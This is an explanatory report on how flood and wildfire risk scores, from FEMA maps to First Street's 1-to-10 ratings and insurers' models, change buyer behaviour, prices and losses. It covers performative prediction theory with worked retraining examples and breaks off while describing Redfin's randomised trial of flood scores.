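# How flood and wildfire risk scores change the places they assess

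## What flood and wildfire scores measure and who uses them

A flood or wildfire risk score is a number or band that rates the danger to one property or small area. Government agencies, insurers and private modelling firms produce them. In the United States, where most of the research has taken place, the oldest are the zones on federal flood maps. The best known of the newer ones are the 1-to-10 scores that the company First Street publishes for individual addresses. Home buyers, insurers, lenders, builders and local governments act on these scores. Their actions change what homes sell for, who can insure them and how much damage the next flood or fire does, so a score can change some of the danger it measures.

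In a hypothetical example, First Street gives a flood score of 9 out of 10 to a creekside house with its ground floor raised three feet above the soil on piers.

A buyer will probably see that 9 while browsing listings, and may then offer less for the creek house or look at another one. Zillow, Redfin and Realtor.com began adding First Street's scores to their listings after the firm's first major report in 2020, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores* (2026). Zillow has since removed the scores from its listings and links to First Street's website instead, but it still shows the federal flood zone on each listing.

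Most homeowner's policies exclude flood damage, as Fortune's *About 6 million more U.S. homes are at risk of flooding* (2026) reports. Flood cover for the creek house would therefore generally come from the National Flood Insurance Program, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs. FEMA prices the policy with its own rating system, Risk Rating 2.0, whose inputs include the property's elevation, its distance to water and the frequency of floods (Horn, *National Flood Insurance Program*, 2022). Some private insurers, however, use First Street's data, Claims Journal reports.

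The lender has to consult FEMA's map. Any federal entity that makes, guarantees or buys mortgages must require flood insurance on homes inside the Special Flood Hazard Area, the zone with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. If the creek house lies outside that zone, the requirement does not apply, even if First Street scores the house a 9. Banks may also consider private scores. In *A new ratings industry is emerging to help homebuyers assess climate risks* (2021), the economist Matthew Kahn predicted that banks would use these scores and offer less generous loans for riskier properties, but he had no lending data to support the prediction.

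The town planner works from the federal map too. A community must adopt the map in local or state law and enforce minimum building standards inside the flood zone for its residents to have access to federal flood insurance. More than 22,000 communities had done so by November 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2024). First Street's score of 9 has no legal force in the planning office, though a planner can read it.

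### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The loss from a flood or fire depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hazard is the physical event at a place and its yearly probability, such as a 1% chance each year of two feet of water around a house by a creek. Exposure is the people, buildings and money located where the hazard can strike. A deep flood on an empty field causes almost no loss because little is exposed. Vulnerability is how much damage a given building suffers from a given hazard. A house with a raised floor has low vulnerability to a shallow flood because the water passes underneath.

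Vulnerability is the easiest of these to change quickly. An owner can fit ember-resistant vents or clear brush in a few weekends, and can raise a house within a year or so. Exposure grows with every new building, so a developer can add a lot in two or three years, while moving an existing town out of a floodplain takes decades. Hazard mostly depends on rainfall, sea level, terrain and vegetation, which homeowners can do little about, but public works can change it. FEMA has separate zone codes for land where a flood protection system is under construction and land where a levee is under repair, and the Congressional Research Service lists changes to levees and sand dunes among the usual reasons for redrawing a map.

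For wildfire, hazard, exposure and vulnerability overlap because buildings burn. *Wildfire Risk Indices & the Built Environment* (Thompson, Young and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 150 models, reports and studies and evaluated 59 of the models more closely. It explains that buildings add to the hazard because they are fuel, and to exposure when they stand close enough to pass more heat and embers to each other. A flammable building is also more vulnerable itself. The paper therefore treats fire spread between structures as a fourth component of risk, which most existing models do not represent directly. An owner who replaces a wooden roof also makes the neighbours safer, but few scores will reflect the neighbours' lower risk.

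### Federal flood maps

FEMA's flood maps come from physical simulation. Engineers use a hydrologic model to estimate how much water a rare storm sends down a river, then a hydraulic model to estimate how high that water rises along the banks. FEMA accepts only numerical models it has approved, according to the glossary on its *Mapping Information Platform*. The models mainly use records of past flows and surveys of the ground. Engineers don't train the maps on insurance claims, and the zone boundaries don't reflect how any particular house is built.

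FEMA's *Flood Zones* defines the Special Flood Hazard Area as the land that would be under water in a flood with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year. Land between that area and the limit of the flood with a 0.2% yearly chance is classed as moderate hazard, and land beyond that as minimal hazard. Of these boundaries, only the 1% line affects whether a lender must require flood insurance on a home.

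A 1% yearly chance sounds small, but over a 30-year mortgage it adds up. If the yearly chance p stays constant and the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood in 30 years is

1 − (1 − p)³⁰

which gives 26% for p = 0.01 and about 6% for p = 0.002.

FEMA's flood maps have known gaps. GAO's *FEMA Flood Maps* (2021), from the audit office of the US Congress, found that the maps it examined left out heavy rainfall that overwhelms storm drains and did not reflect the best available climate science. Some communities still use maps from the 1980s, and an update can take three to five years or more. Other methods classify more homes as at risk. First Street's model estimates that about 1.7 times as many properties face a 1% annual chance of flooding as FEMA's zone contains, according to Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues (2024), in *Expecting Climate Change*. An estimate in Fortune suggests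 that FEMA's maps miss about 6 million at-risk homes.

### First Street's 1-to-10 scores

First Street's flood score is also based on physical simulation. First Street Foundation's *First National Flood Risk Assessment* describes simulations of floods ranging from those expected once every two years to those expected once every 500 years, under conditions at five-year intervals from 2020 to 2050. The model estimates water depths from rivers, rain and the sea on a grid of three-metre cells. It relies less on statistics, which the modellers use to infer flows in streams without gauges from similar streams that have them. The firm then estimates how likely it is that at least one inch of water will reach a building's outline within 30 years, and how deep the water would be. First Street's *How is my Flood Factor calculated?* explains that either a greater likelihood or a greater depth raises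 the score.

For wildfire the firm simulates more than 100 million fires under 2022 conditions and as many again under 2052 conditions. About 8 million in each set grow into significant fires, and the firm counts how many of those reach the home. The simulation is physical, but several of its inputs come from records: a US Forest Service dataset of vegetation, the locations of past fires, which suggest where new ones will start, and weather data, which determine how far embers travel. The cut-offs below come from the flood page and from First Street's *How is my Fire Factor calculated?*

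| Score | Wildfire: chance of burning over 30 years | Flood: chance of water reaching the building over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, and no embers | Under 0.2% in every year of the model |
| 2 | Under 0.1%, or embers only | 6% or more guarantees at least a 2 |
| 3 | 0.1–1% | Depends on depth as well |
| 4 | 1–3% | 26% or more guarantees at least a 4 |
| 5 | 3–7% | 80% or more guarantees at least a 5 |
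| 6 | 7–14% | 99% or more guarantees at least a 6 |
| 7 | 14–26% | Depends on depth as well |
| 8 | 26–45% | Depends on depth as well |
| 9 | 45–60% | Depends on depth as well |
| 10 | Over 60% | Depends on depth as well |

The table's flood cut-offs at 6% and 26% are FEMA's 0.2% and 1% annual thresholds counted over 30 years, so the two systems use the same thresholds even where they disagree about a given house. Buyers can't compare the probabilities of fire and flood by comparing the scores, because the same score stands for different odds in the two columns. A home with a 30% chance of burning gets an 8 for fire, while a home with a 30% chance of shallow water could get a 4 for flood.

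Both scores measure the hazard at a building's location and do not forecast damage. Matthew Eby, First Street's founder and chief executive, told Bloomberg in a story that Carrier Management (2025) carried, "Our scores aren't telling you how likely that home is to be damaged." He said they show the exposure level of the place where the structure sits, which this report calls the hazard. In the story's example, a house has two feet of floodwater around it but its first floor is at three feet, so the score is high and the damage is zero.

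The imaginary creek house's score of 9 reflects water reaching the building's outline on the ground, so its piers don't affect the score. If the owner had raised the floor from one foot to three feet last year, the living space would now stay dry in a two-foot flood, but the score would still be 9. The score can also understate the risk. First Street's *The likelihood and depth of water reaching the building footprint* acknowledges that a house with a basement can take in water at low depths and still have a low score.

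First Street estimates damage separately from its risk scores. Its *Flood Damage Methodology* converts flood depth and likelihood into an expected repair cost in dollars. For wildfire, according to First Street's *Where does the information used to calculate home vulnerability come from?*, the firm estimates damage from aerial photographs and building records but leaves the estimate out of the 1-to-10 score. To develop that estimate, analysts studied buildings that past fires had destroyed or damaged and identified traits associated with survival, including the slope of the lot and the material of the outer walls, according to First Street's *The methodology behind Fire Factor*.

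### Insurers' wildfire scores

Outsiders know much less about the scores that insurers use for wildfire. Most insurers subscribe to proprietary models, which Thompson and colleagues left out of their review because the vendors conceal the methods. The public models they reviewed show what such scores might be based on. Some simulate how fire spreads through vegetation or a community. Statistical models are instead fitted to records of which structures burned. Others rate a building's roof, eaves, windows and decks without estimating how likely a fire is. Many combine these methods. The output is usually a position on a scale from low to high, which need not correspond to any stated probability.

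Risk scores can take in much more than the house itself. In KQED's *How Climate Prediction Tech is Reshaping the Insurance Industry* (2024), a local insurance agent in California's Sierra foothills says that the scores reflect nearness to water sources, fire services and vegetation, and that insurers use them to decide on renewals and premiums. A spokesman for the state's insurance department says that over two decades insurers have gone from judging a home almost entirely on its own features to using satellite images of its surroundings. The story also reports that the Hartford cancelled the policy on Kathy Lafayette's family home in Grass Valley after 35 years, saying the owners had not done enough to protect their 6.25 acres from fire. Lafayette's mother had spent more than $3,000 on that work the same year. Lafayette suspects that an overgrown vacant lot next door counted against them,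 but people outside the company cannot tell whether it did.

Public models can have similar gaps. CarbonPlan (2026) says its own fire risk model omits important factors, including fire-resistant construction and cleared space around the home.

### Catastrophe models

A catastrophe model is software that simulates many possible disasters and estimates the losses to a set of properties. It combines hazard, exposure and vulnerability in sequence. For the hazard, the modeller generates a large catalogue of events, each with a yearly rate, and uses mostly physics to simulate the water depth or flame intensity at every insured address. For vulnerability, the software uses damage curves to convert that intensity into a share of the building's value. Engineers derive these curves mostly from data, such as past claims and tests, and partly from judgement. The software then applies policy terms, such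 as deductibles.

The number that comes out is money. The most common one is the average annual loss, which for a single house is the sum over all events of

yearly rate × loss if the event happens

Suppose the catalogue for the creek house held only two floods, one of two feet at a rate of 1% a year and one of four feet at 0.2%. If the floor is at one foot and the floods cause losses of $50,000 and $110,000, the average annual loss is $500 plus $220, or $720. If the floor is at three feet, the smaller flood does no damage and the larger one causes a loss of $60,000, so the average annual loss drops to $120. These amounts are invented, but they show why raising a house can lower a catastrophe model's loss estimate without changing a score for hazard alone.

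First Street built a similar model for wildfire with the engineering firm Arup. Arup used roof and siding materials to estimate whether a building would ignite and what the financial loss would then be, and combined this with First Street's simulated fires (Landers 2022). Insurers want such estimates for whole regions, to set prices and buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers), and for single homes, to decide which ones to cover. Most catastrophe models are private. Florida and California are leading the way on public ones, for hurricanes and wildfires respectively, according to RealClimate's *Who should pay?* (2025).

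### What a performative effect is

A performative effect is a change in an outcome caused by the prediction made about it. If a house by a creek sells cheaply because everyone in town remembers the last flood, its flood score did not affect the price, however closely the two match. Finding a performative effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if nobody had seen the score.

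A prediction is self-fulfilling when publishing it moves the outcome closer to what was predicted. Buyers may take a flood score of 9 as a warning that a house will lose value. If enough of them do, they bid less and the house loses value even without a flood. In late 2020, Redfin showed First Street's flood scores to a random selection of its users in a trial covering 17.5 million people. Among users who had been browsing high-risk homes, those who saw the scores bid on homes with flood scores about 57% lower than the homes the comparison group bid on. Fairweather and colleagues found that the information also changed sale prices.

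A self-negating prediction leads people to act in ways that make it less accurate. For example, when FEMA draws a flood zone, the town requires new houses there to meet stricter standards, and the next flood does less damage than it otherwise would have. The Congressional Research Service repeats FEMA's own estimate that the National Flood Insurance Program's floodplain standards prevent almost $2.4 billion in losses a year. That estimate covers the standards as a whole, so the share due to the maps is unknown.

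What buyers and builders do in response to a flood score doesn't change how high the creek rises, so a score for flood hazard alone stays as accurate as it was unless someone responds by building a levee or a drain. But people who believe a forecast of prices, claims or dollars of damage can change the outcome by acting on it.

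## Modelling how a score changes the outcome it predicts

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern described the problem of forecasts that change their own outcomes. He argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause activity that changed the outcome. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on such effects (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), reports that Morgenstern thought the problem affected predictions about society in general, which he distinguished from forecasts of natural events. His distinction would class a forecast of water depth as natural and a forecast of a house's repair bills as social.

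### Whether a published forecast can come true

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, were more hopeful than Morgenstern. They argued that a forecaster can in principle allow for the public's reaction and publish a forecast that still comes true. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions, which can change events, from private ones, which don't. In that sense, an insurer's confidential wildfire score is public if the insurer drops customers because of it.

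A simple graph shows Simon's argument. The forecast might be the share of a neighbourhood's building value that floods will destroy over the next 30 years, a number between 0 and 1. The graph is a square with the published forecast along the bottom, the resulting outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. A curve shows the outcome that follows from each forecast. It starts on the left edge, where it can't be below the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, where it can't be above it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecaster who publishes the number at that point will be right.

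The drawing proves that such a number exists but gives no practical way to find it, as Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. The proof also fails if a small change in the score makes the outcome jump, which could easily happen with homes because many decisions about them depend on cut-offs, such as FEMA's 1% line for flood insurance.

### A worked example of retraining

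Suppose an insurer scores a neighbourhood by the flood loss it expects per house each year, in thousands of dollars. Write ŷ for the score and y for the loss that follows:

y = a + εŷ

Here a is the loss if nobody reacts to the score, and ε (epsilon) is the change in the loss for each one-unit increase in the score. In this invented example, a = 1, meaning a loss of $1,000 per house, and the first score is also 1. At the end of each year, the insurer uses that year's actual loss as the next score. This is a very simple form of retraining, which means refitting a model to new data.

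| Score | ε = −0.5 | ε = +0.5 | ε = −1.2, losses never below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Third | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0.625 | 1.875 | 0 |
| Fifth | 0.688 | 1.938 | 1 |
| Long run | 0.667 | 2 | Keeps swinging |

With ε = −0.5, people respond to a higher score by protecting their property more. Owners who see a score of 1 move their boilers upstairs and fit flood barriers, and losses fall to 0.5. The insurer then lowers the score to 0.5, owners make less effort, and losses rise to 0.75. Each swing is half the size of the one before. The score settles where it equals the loss it causes, at a/(1 − ε), which is 1/1.5, or about 0.667.

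With ε = +0.5, people respond to the score by disinvesting. Owners who expect their homes to lose value put off repairs, and a town with a shrinking tax base lets its drains clog. Losses rise to 1.5, the insurer raises the score, and owners spend even less. The score climbs towards 1/0.5, or 2. With a stronger reaction, at ε = +1.2, the score would go from 1 to 2.2 to 3.64 and keep growing until losses reached the whole value of the houses.

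With ε = −1.2, people protect their homes and then stop. The first score prompts so much work that losses fall to zero. (The formula gives −0.2, but a loss can't be negative.) The insurer then publishes a score of 0, owners let the protection lapse, and losses return to 1. This pattern fits brush clearing, which owners have to repeat every year, much better than it fits raising a house. A score of 0.455 would prove accurate if the insurer published it, but retraining doesn't lead to it. Even if the insurer started at 0.5, the next scores would be 0.4, 0.52, 0.376 and 0.549, each further from 0.455 than the last.

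### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2021), using a framework they first presented in 2020. Their models can have many inputs and score many houses at once. The symbol θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers a modeller fits, such as the weight a pricing model gives to distance from a creek. One record z contains a house's features and its outcome.

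Ordinary machine learning assumes that the records come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with a distribution map, D(θ), which is the rule for what data the world produces once model θ is in use. They then measure the model's error on those data. Machine-learning papers call the error measure ℓ(z; θ) a "loss", but "error" avoids confusion with flood losses. The performative risk of a model is

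PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if it is still the best fit to the data its own use produces. Writing θₛ for a stable model:

θₛ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θₛ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a smaller performative risk:

θₒ = the θ that minimises PR(θ)

A modeller can test for stability by checking whether another model would better fit the data produced under the current one. Testing for optimality would require knowing how the data would change under every alternative model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that this makes optimality much harder to confirm, since a modeller generally cannot learn from one model's data how another would perform once in use.

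Retraining can settle only if the world doesn't react too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues express the strength of the reaction as a sensitivity, ε:

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

The distance between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that records would have to move to turn one set into the other. Sensitivity is never negative because it measures only the size of a reaction, not its direction. In the worked example, ε = −0.5 and ε = +0.5 both have a sensitivity of 0.5.

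The condition for retraining to settle is

ε < γ/β

where γ (gamma) and β (beta) describe the error measure. γ is the least amount by which the error curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values. β limits how much the slope of the error can change when a record changes by one unit.

The proof compares two versions of a model before and after a round of retraining. If the versions differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average error by at most βεd. Because the error curves by at least γ, the best-fitting parameters for the two sets of data differ by at most βεd/γ. If βε/γ is less than 1, each round of retraining brings the two versions closer together, and any starting model ends up at the same stable one.

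For squared error, (y − ŷ)², γ and β are both 2, so the limit on ε is 1. At a sensitivity of 0.5, which is below the limit, the distance to the stable score halves each year, as the table shows for both protection and disinvestment. The scores swing when the sensitivity is 1.2, which is above the limit.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that all the conditions matter. If the reaction is too strong, or the error measure has the wrong shape, retraining never settles in some cases. In their example with an error measure that is a straight line instead of a curve, retraining alternates between 1 and −1 however weak the reaction is. They tested the theory on simulated loan applicants, using real credit records and an assumed rule for how applicants change their finances to get a better score. The simulation can check that the mathematics works under that rule, but it can't measure how strongly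 real borrowers react, let alone homeowners.

Above the limit, a stable model may be too hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that the problem can become PPAD-hard when the sensitivity is only slightly above the limit, if the modeller wants a precise enough answer. Computer scientists doubt that any fast general method exists for PPAD-hard problems. An insurer that publishes a single number could still find 0.455 by trial and error, but that might not be possible for an insurer with a large pricing model.

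### Why an accurate score can do harm

A score is calibrated if, among the homes that get a given forecast, the average outcome matches the forecast. The score of 2 in the disinvestment example is calibrated, because the insurer predicts a loss of $2,000 per house and that is the loss that occurs. The loss would have been $1,000 per house if nobody had reacted to the score, so using the score doubled it. Someone comparing the insurer's predictions with its claims would still find no error.

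The score of 2 is also performatively optimal, because its error is zero and no other score can do better. A score of 0 would limit the loss to 1, but its prediction would be off by $1,000 per house. Performative risk includes that error but not the extra damage that occurs with a score of 2. A designer can add harm to the measure, but then has to decide what the model should predict and whose losses to include.

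Perdomo gives a more extreme example, adapted here to flooding. Suppose the chance that a house floods is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher forecasts. If an insurer forecasts 0% for every house, 1% of them flood. If it forecasts 100%, 99% flood. Both forecasts have an average squared error of 0.01, the lowest possible, even though the second leads to 99 times as many flooded houses. No fixed forecast is calibrated in this example, but an insurer can come as close as it likes by choosing at random between 50% and a slightly higher number. Its average squared error is then about 0.25, the highest possible here. Real homeowners should be expected to react much less strongly than this. Perdomo uses the example to show that forecasts can be calibrated and still have the greatest possible error, and that forecasts with the lowest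 possible error can lead to very different outcomes.

A calibrated score can also mislead in the protective case, where it settles at 0.667, the correct loss for a neighbourhood whose owners keep up their barriers. An owner who takes 0.667 as the danger of doing nothing will underestimate that danger by a third. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a similar effect in hospitals. A model predicts that a patient is likely to be readmitted, staff arrange extra follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The records then show a patient with high-risk features and a good outcome. If the hospital retrains the model on these records without accounting for the extra care, it will underestimate the risk those features carry.

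Stable and optimal models can also differ. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same formulas work for houses. Suppose half the houses in a town are low-lying and half are on higher ground. Without any reaction to the predictions, 60% of the low-lying houses and 40% of the higher ones would have a claim over some long period. The model predicts 50% plus θ for low-lying houses and 50% minus θ for higher ones. The reaction then raises the actual rate for low-lying houses by 0.2θ and lowers it for higher ones by the same amount.

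The stable model has θ = 0.1/(1 − 0.2), or 0.125. It predicts claims at 62.5% of low houses, which matches the share that have them. The optimal model has θ = 0.1/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.167. It predicts claims at 66.7% of low houses, but only 63.3% have them. Its average squared error is slightly lower (0.2333 compared with 0.2344) because exaggerating the difference between the two groups makes their claims easier to predict. An insurer that minimises this error therefore overstates the danger to low houses and causes more claims there than it would with the stable model.

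Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when reactions are weak and the error measure meets certain conditions. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case in which the stable model has the largest performative risk of all the available models whenever ε is greater than γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining. When ε is between half the limit and the limit itself, retraining in their example reliably settles on the worst model. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people feel reassured because they hear their own ideas repeated. An insurer in that position would see no reason in its data to change anything.

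### Learning, steering and performative power

A modeller can reduce error by learning or by steering. Learning means fitting the world as it is now. Steering means changing the world so that the model fits it better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two by imagining a switch from the current model φ (phi) to a new model θ. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average error of the new model on the data produced by the old one:

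PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term measures learning. The part in brackets measures steering, which is the change in error once the data change in response to the new model.

In the disinvestment example, suppose the insurer's current score is 1 and losses are 1.5. If the insurer raises the score to 1.5, it matches today's losses exactly, but losses then rise to 1.75, leaving a squared error of 0.0625. If the insurer raises the score to 2 instead, the squared error on today's losses is 0.25, but it falls to zero when losses rise to 2. An analyst who looked only at the final error would prefer the score of 2. The insurer could choose that score without intending any harm, because a procedure that minimises error after publication will also select it.

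*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a paper on public policy for learning systems, makes the related criticism that success in performative prediction amounts to making the population highly predictable. Homeowners might prefer a neighbourhood with smaller losses to one whose losses an insurer can predict.

How far a firm can steer people depends on its performative power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define this as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause by any action open to it:

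P = the maximum over actions f of the average over people u of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is person u's current data, and z_f(u) is what that person's data would be if the firm took action f. For a property website, the action might be showing flood scores, and the distance might be the change in the flood score of the homes a user bids on. Because P is a maximum, the measured effect of any one action gives a lower bound on P. Redfin's power over users who had been browsing high-risk homes was therefore at least as large as the shift in their bids in its randomised trial.

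Extending such a result to a whole market requires assuming that one person's response doesn't affect another's. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner expect this to hold for clicks on search advertisements over a short period, because users generally don't see each other's clicks. The assumption is less plausible for housing, because buyers compete for the same homes. If many of them avoid one street, its lower prices may attract others.

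A firm's performative power also limits what it can gain by steering. A firm with none must take conditions as they are, as a small farm must accept the market price of wheat. Morgenstern had already noticed that a single dominant forecast has a different effect from several competing ones. In a simple model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms selling perfect substitutes have none. Competition between home insurers may do less to reduce the power of a risk score if they all buy it from the same vendor, because an owner who changes insurer will get the same score.

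### How well the theory fits flood and wildfire scores

The strength of a reaction depends on the outcome as well as the score. First Street's flood score usually has an ε of about zero for water depth but may have a substantial one for sale prices, so a single figure for how performative a flood score is would mean little.

The theory of retraining also assumes that someone refits the model to outcomes the score has affected, which seldom happens with simulated flood scores. If claims fall because owners have raised their houses, the next simulation won't produce a lower score. Public works can create a slower loop, for example when a town builds a levee in response to its flood zone and FEMA later redraws the map. This loop may take a decade or more, and the score changes because the hazard itself has changed.

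Insurers' pricing models fit the theory better because insurers refit them to claims, and statistical wildfire models fit it better for a similar reason. If owners of homes with wooden roofs clear more brush because they get high scores, fewer of those homes burn, and the next version of the model may underestimate how much a wooden roof adds to the risk.

Insurers also affect which claims they see. Fybish and Susnjak describe a feedback loop in lending where a lender's later data include only the loans it approved. An insurer that declines homes with high scores likewise gets no claims from them, so it can't tell from its own records whether it was right to decline them.

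#### Slow reactions and rare disasters

In the basic framework, data respond fully to a new model before the next round of retraining. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* describes this as a very strong form of feedback, in which the full effect comes at once. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that the time needed varies widely. Drivers can adjust to a navigation system within hours, but loan applicants may take years to learn how a new scoring model works. The time owners take to raise their houses, or towns to build drains, is surely closer to that of the loan applicants.

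Modellers can run many rounds of retraining on a computer if they can simulate people's reactions. Waiting for real people to react may make retraining too slow to be practical, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution. The wait is longer for disasters because most years provide no data on the largest losses. The chance that a 1% flood doesn't occur in ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. An insurer could refit its model every year for ten years without seeing how the neighbourhood's new barriers perform in such a flood.

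#### Reactions that depend on history

The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. A raised house breaks this assumption because it stays raised after the score falls. If owners' first response is permanent in the example with ε = −1.2, losses fall to zero, the next score is 0, and losses stay at zero instead of swinging as they do in the table.

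Gradual reactions can also reduce the swings in losses. Suppose owners respond to the average of this year's score and their previous impression of the danger, which starts at zero. With the same ε of −1.2, yearly losses are 0.4, 0.46 and 0.454, and soon settle near 0.455. The basic theory predicts endless swings at that strength, so it can overstate the instability of a place where people change their habits slowly.

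Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version of the framework for such cases, which other researchers call stateful. It replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the new model and the current data and gives the next set of data. A result is then stable when people have stopped adapting to the model and the model is the best fit to how they now behave. Researchers have proved that retraining can reach such a result under conditions similar to those in the original framework. To use the transition map for homes, however, a modeller would need to know how quickly owners adapt and which changes they later undo.

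Some of the literature also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own score. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail in a school with a limited budget, where extra help for one pupil leaves less for another. Wildfire is an even clearer exception because it spreads from house to house.

#### Cut-offs

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the requirement that people react smoothly. It gives the example of Wisconsin schools, where pupils get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, so their actual chance jumps at that point. A county could create the same kind of jump by clearing brush around every home with a wildfire score of at least 0.5. If clearing prevents a loss that would otherwise be 1, no single score matches the resulting loss, because a score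 of 0.5 or more leads to a loss of 0 and any lower score leads to a loss of 1.

Retraining on the latest year alone would make the score alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Farina and Perdomo show that a modeller can do better by retraining on all past data and then choosing at random among the resulting versions of the model. However people react, no single alternative model would have had a meaningfully smaller error on the data this mixture produces. The result also holds when several firms affect the same people and when reactions depend on history.

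In the smooth example with ε = −1.2, using the average of all past losses gives scores of 1, 0, 0.5, 0.467 and 0.46, which approach 0.455. Long claims records may therefore protect insurers from some of the instability in the table. With the county's cut-off, the averaged score approaches 0.5, but losses keep alternating between 0 and 1.

Choosing a model version at random would also be awkward for home insurance. Two identical houses could get different scores because the insurer used different versions, which would be hard to justify to the owner with the higher premium. The guarantee also improves slowly. For error measures that curve enough, Farina and Perdomo's bound shrinks in proportion to (1 + ln T)/T, where T is the number of rounds. This is 0.33 after 10 rounds and 0.056 after 100, so an insurer that refits once a year would need 100 years to reach 0.056.

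#### A changing climate

Losses also change for reasons unrelated to any score, such as rising seas or new building costs. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine both kinds of change by treating the data as a mixture. A share α (alpha) comes from sources that don't react to the model, and the rest comes from the distribution map. If α is constant, the condition for retraining to keep up becomes

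ε < γ/((1 − α)β)

People who ignore the score make retraining more stable. If the owners of a quarter of the houses never react and their average loss is always 1, the limit on ε rises from 1 to 1.33, so a reaction of −1.2 no longer causes endless swings. Once losses stay above zero, each swing is a tenth smaller than the last, and the score slowly approaches 0.526.

The unreactive part can change over time, which moves the stable score. Lee and Zrnic show that the extra error from retraining depends on how far the stable score moves in total. In the worked example, if a rises by 0.03 each year, the retrained score is eventually about 0.02 below the loss each year when people respond with protection (ε = −0.5), and 0.06 below it when they respond with disinvestment (ε = +0.5). An insurer that saw only the shortfall could easily mistake all of it for an effect of the climate.

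None of this work gives a value of ε for an actual flood or wildfire score. As far as Kehrenberg and colleagues know, nobody in any field has collected a real-world dataset that records a distribution map. Doing so would require deploying many models and recording what happened under each, which could be very expensive or unethical. Researchers have instead invented the reactions, sometimes adding them to real data. For homes, the available evidence comes from studies of particular changes, such as a website adding scores to its listings. Such a study can measure one step of the loop, but estimating where repeated retraining would lead also requires data on the later steps.

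## Measuring the effect of a published score on buyers and prices

Homes beside rivers and forests often cost more than similar homes elsewhere, despite being more likely to flood or burn, because buyers pay extra for the view, the mooring or the trees. A researcher who only compared the prices of homes with high and low flood scores might therefore conclude that a high score raises a home's price. Past floods can lead to the opposite conclusion, because they lower the prices of the homes they reach, and those homes also tend to have high scores. The researcher could then attribute to the score a drop in price that the flooding caused.

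The choice of method can reverse the result, as Hino and Burke found in *The effect of information about climate risk on property values* (2021). They collected old federal flood maps on compact discs from libraries and matched them to US home sales from 1997 to 2017. They used several methods to estimate how being in the Special Flood Hazard Area affects a home's price.

| Comparison | Sales | Effect on price | 95% interval |
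|---|---|---|---|
| Homes inside the zone with homes outside it | 17.6 million | +1.7% | +0.6% to +2.8% |
| Small areas before and after a new map | 5.64 million | −1.4% | −3.0% to +0.2% |
| The same home before and after a new map | 5.65 million | −2.1% | −4.2% to +0.1% |

Comparing a house's sale prices before and after FEMA redraws its flood map separates the map's effect from the value of being near a river, because the house's distance from the river doesn't change. Most earlier studies compared different homes, often in a single city or county. Their estimates of the effect on price ranged from a 75.5% loss to a 61% gain.

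New maps are released at different dates in different places, so researchers can compare places that have a new map with places that don't have one yet. A website can provide stronger evidence by showing a score to a random half of its users, because apart from seeing the score, the two halves differ only by chance. Where a disclosure law applies on only one side of a boundary, researchers can also compare nearby homes on both sides.

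### The Redfin experiment

The best evidence about buyers comes from Redfin's randomised trial of First Street's flood scores. Over 12 weeks ending on 3 January 2021, half of the 17.5 million users saw the score for every home they viewed, and the other half saw the same pages without the flood section. The score appeared about two-thirds of the way down the page. Users couldn't filter homes by it, and Redfin didn't advertise it or tell sellers about it.

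Fairweather and colleagues based most of their analysis of browsing and bidding on the 1.3 million registered users, because Redfin could be sure that they stayed in the same group when they changed devices. Across all these users, the scores made no measurable difference to the flood risk of the homes they viewed. But among users who had been viewing homes with severe or extreme flood risk, those shown the scores looked at homes with scores 4.7% lower than the comparison group did over the whole trial. The difference grew as they saw more listings, reaching about 12% by the ninth week.

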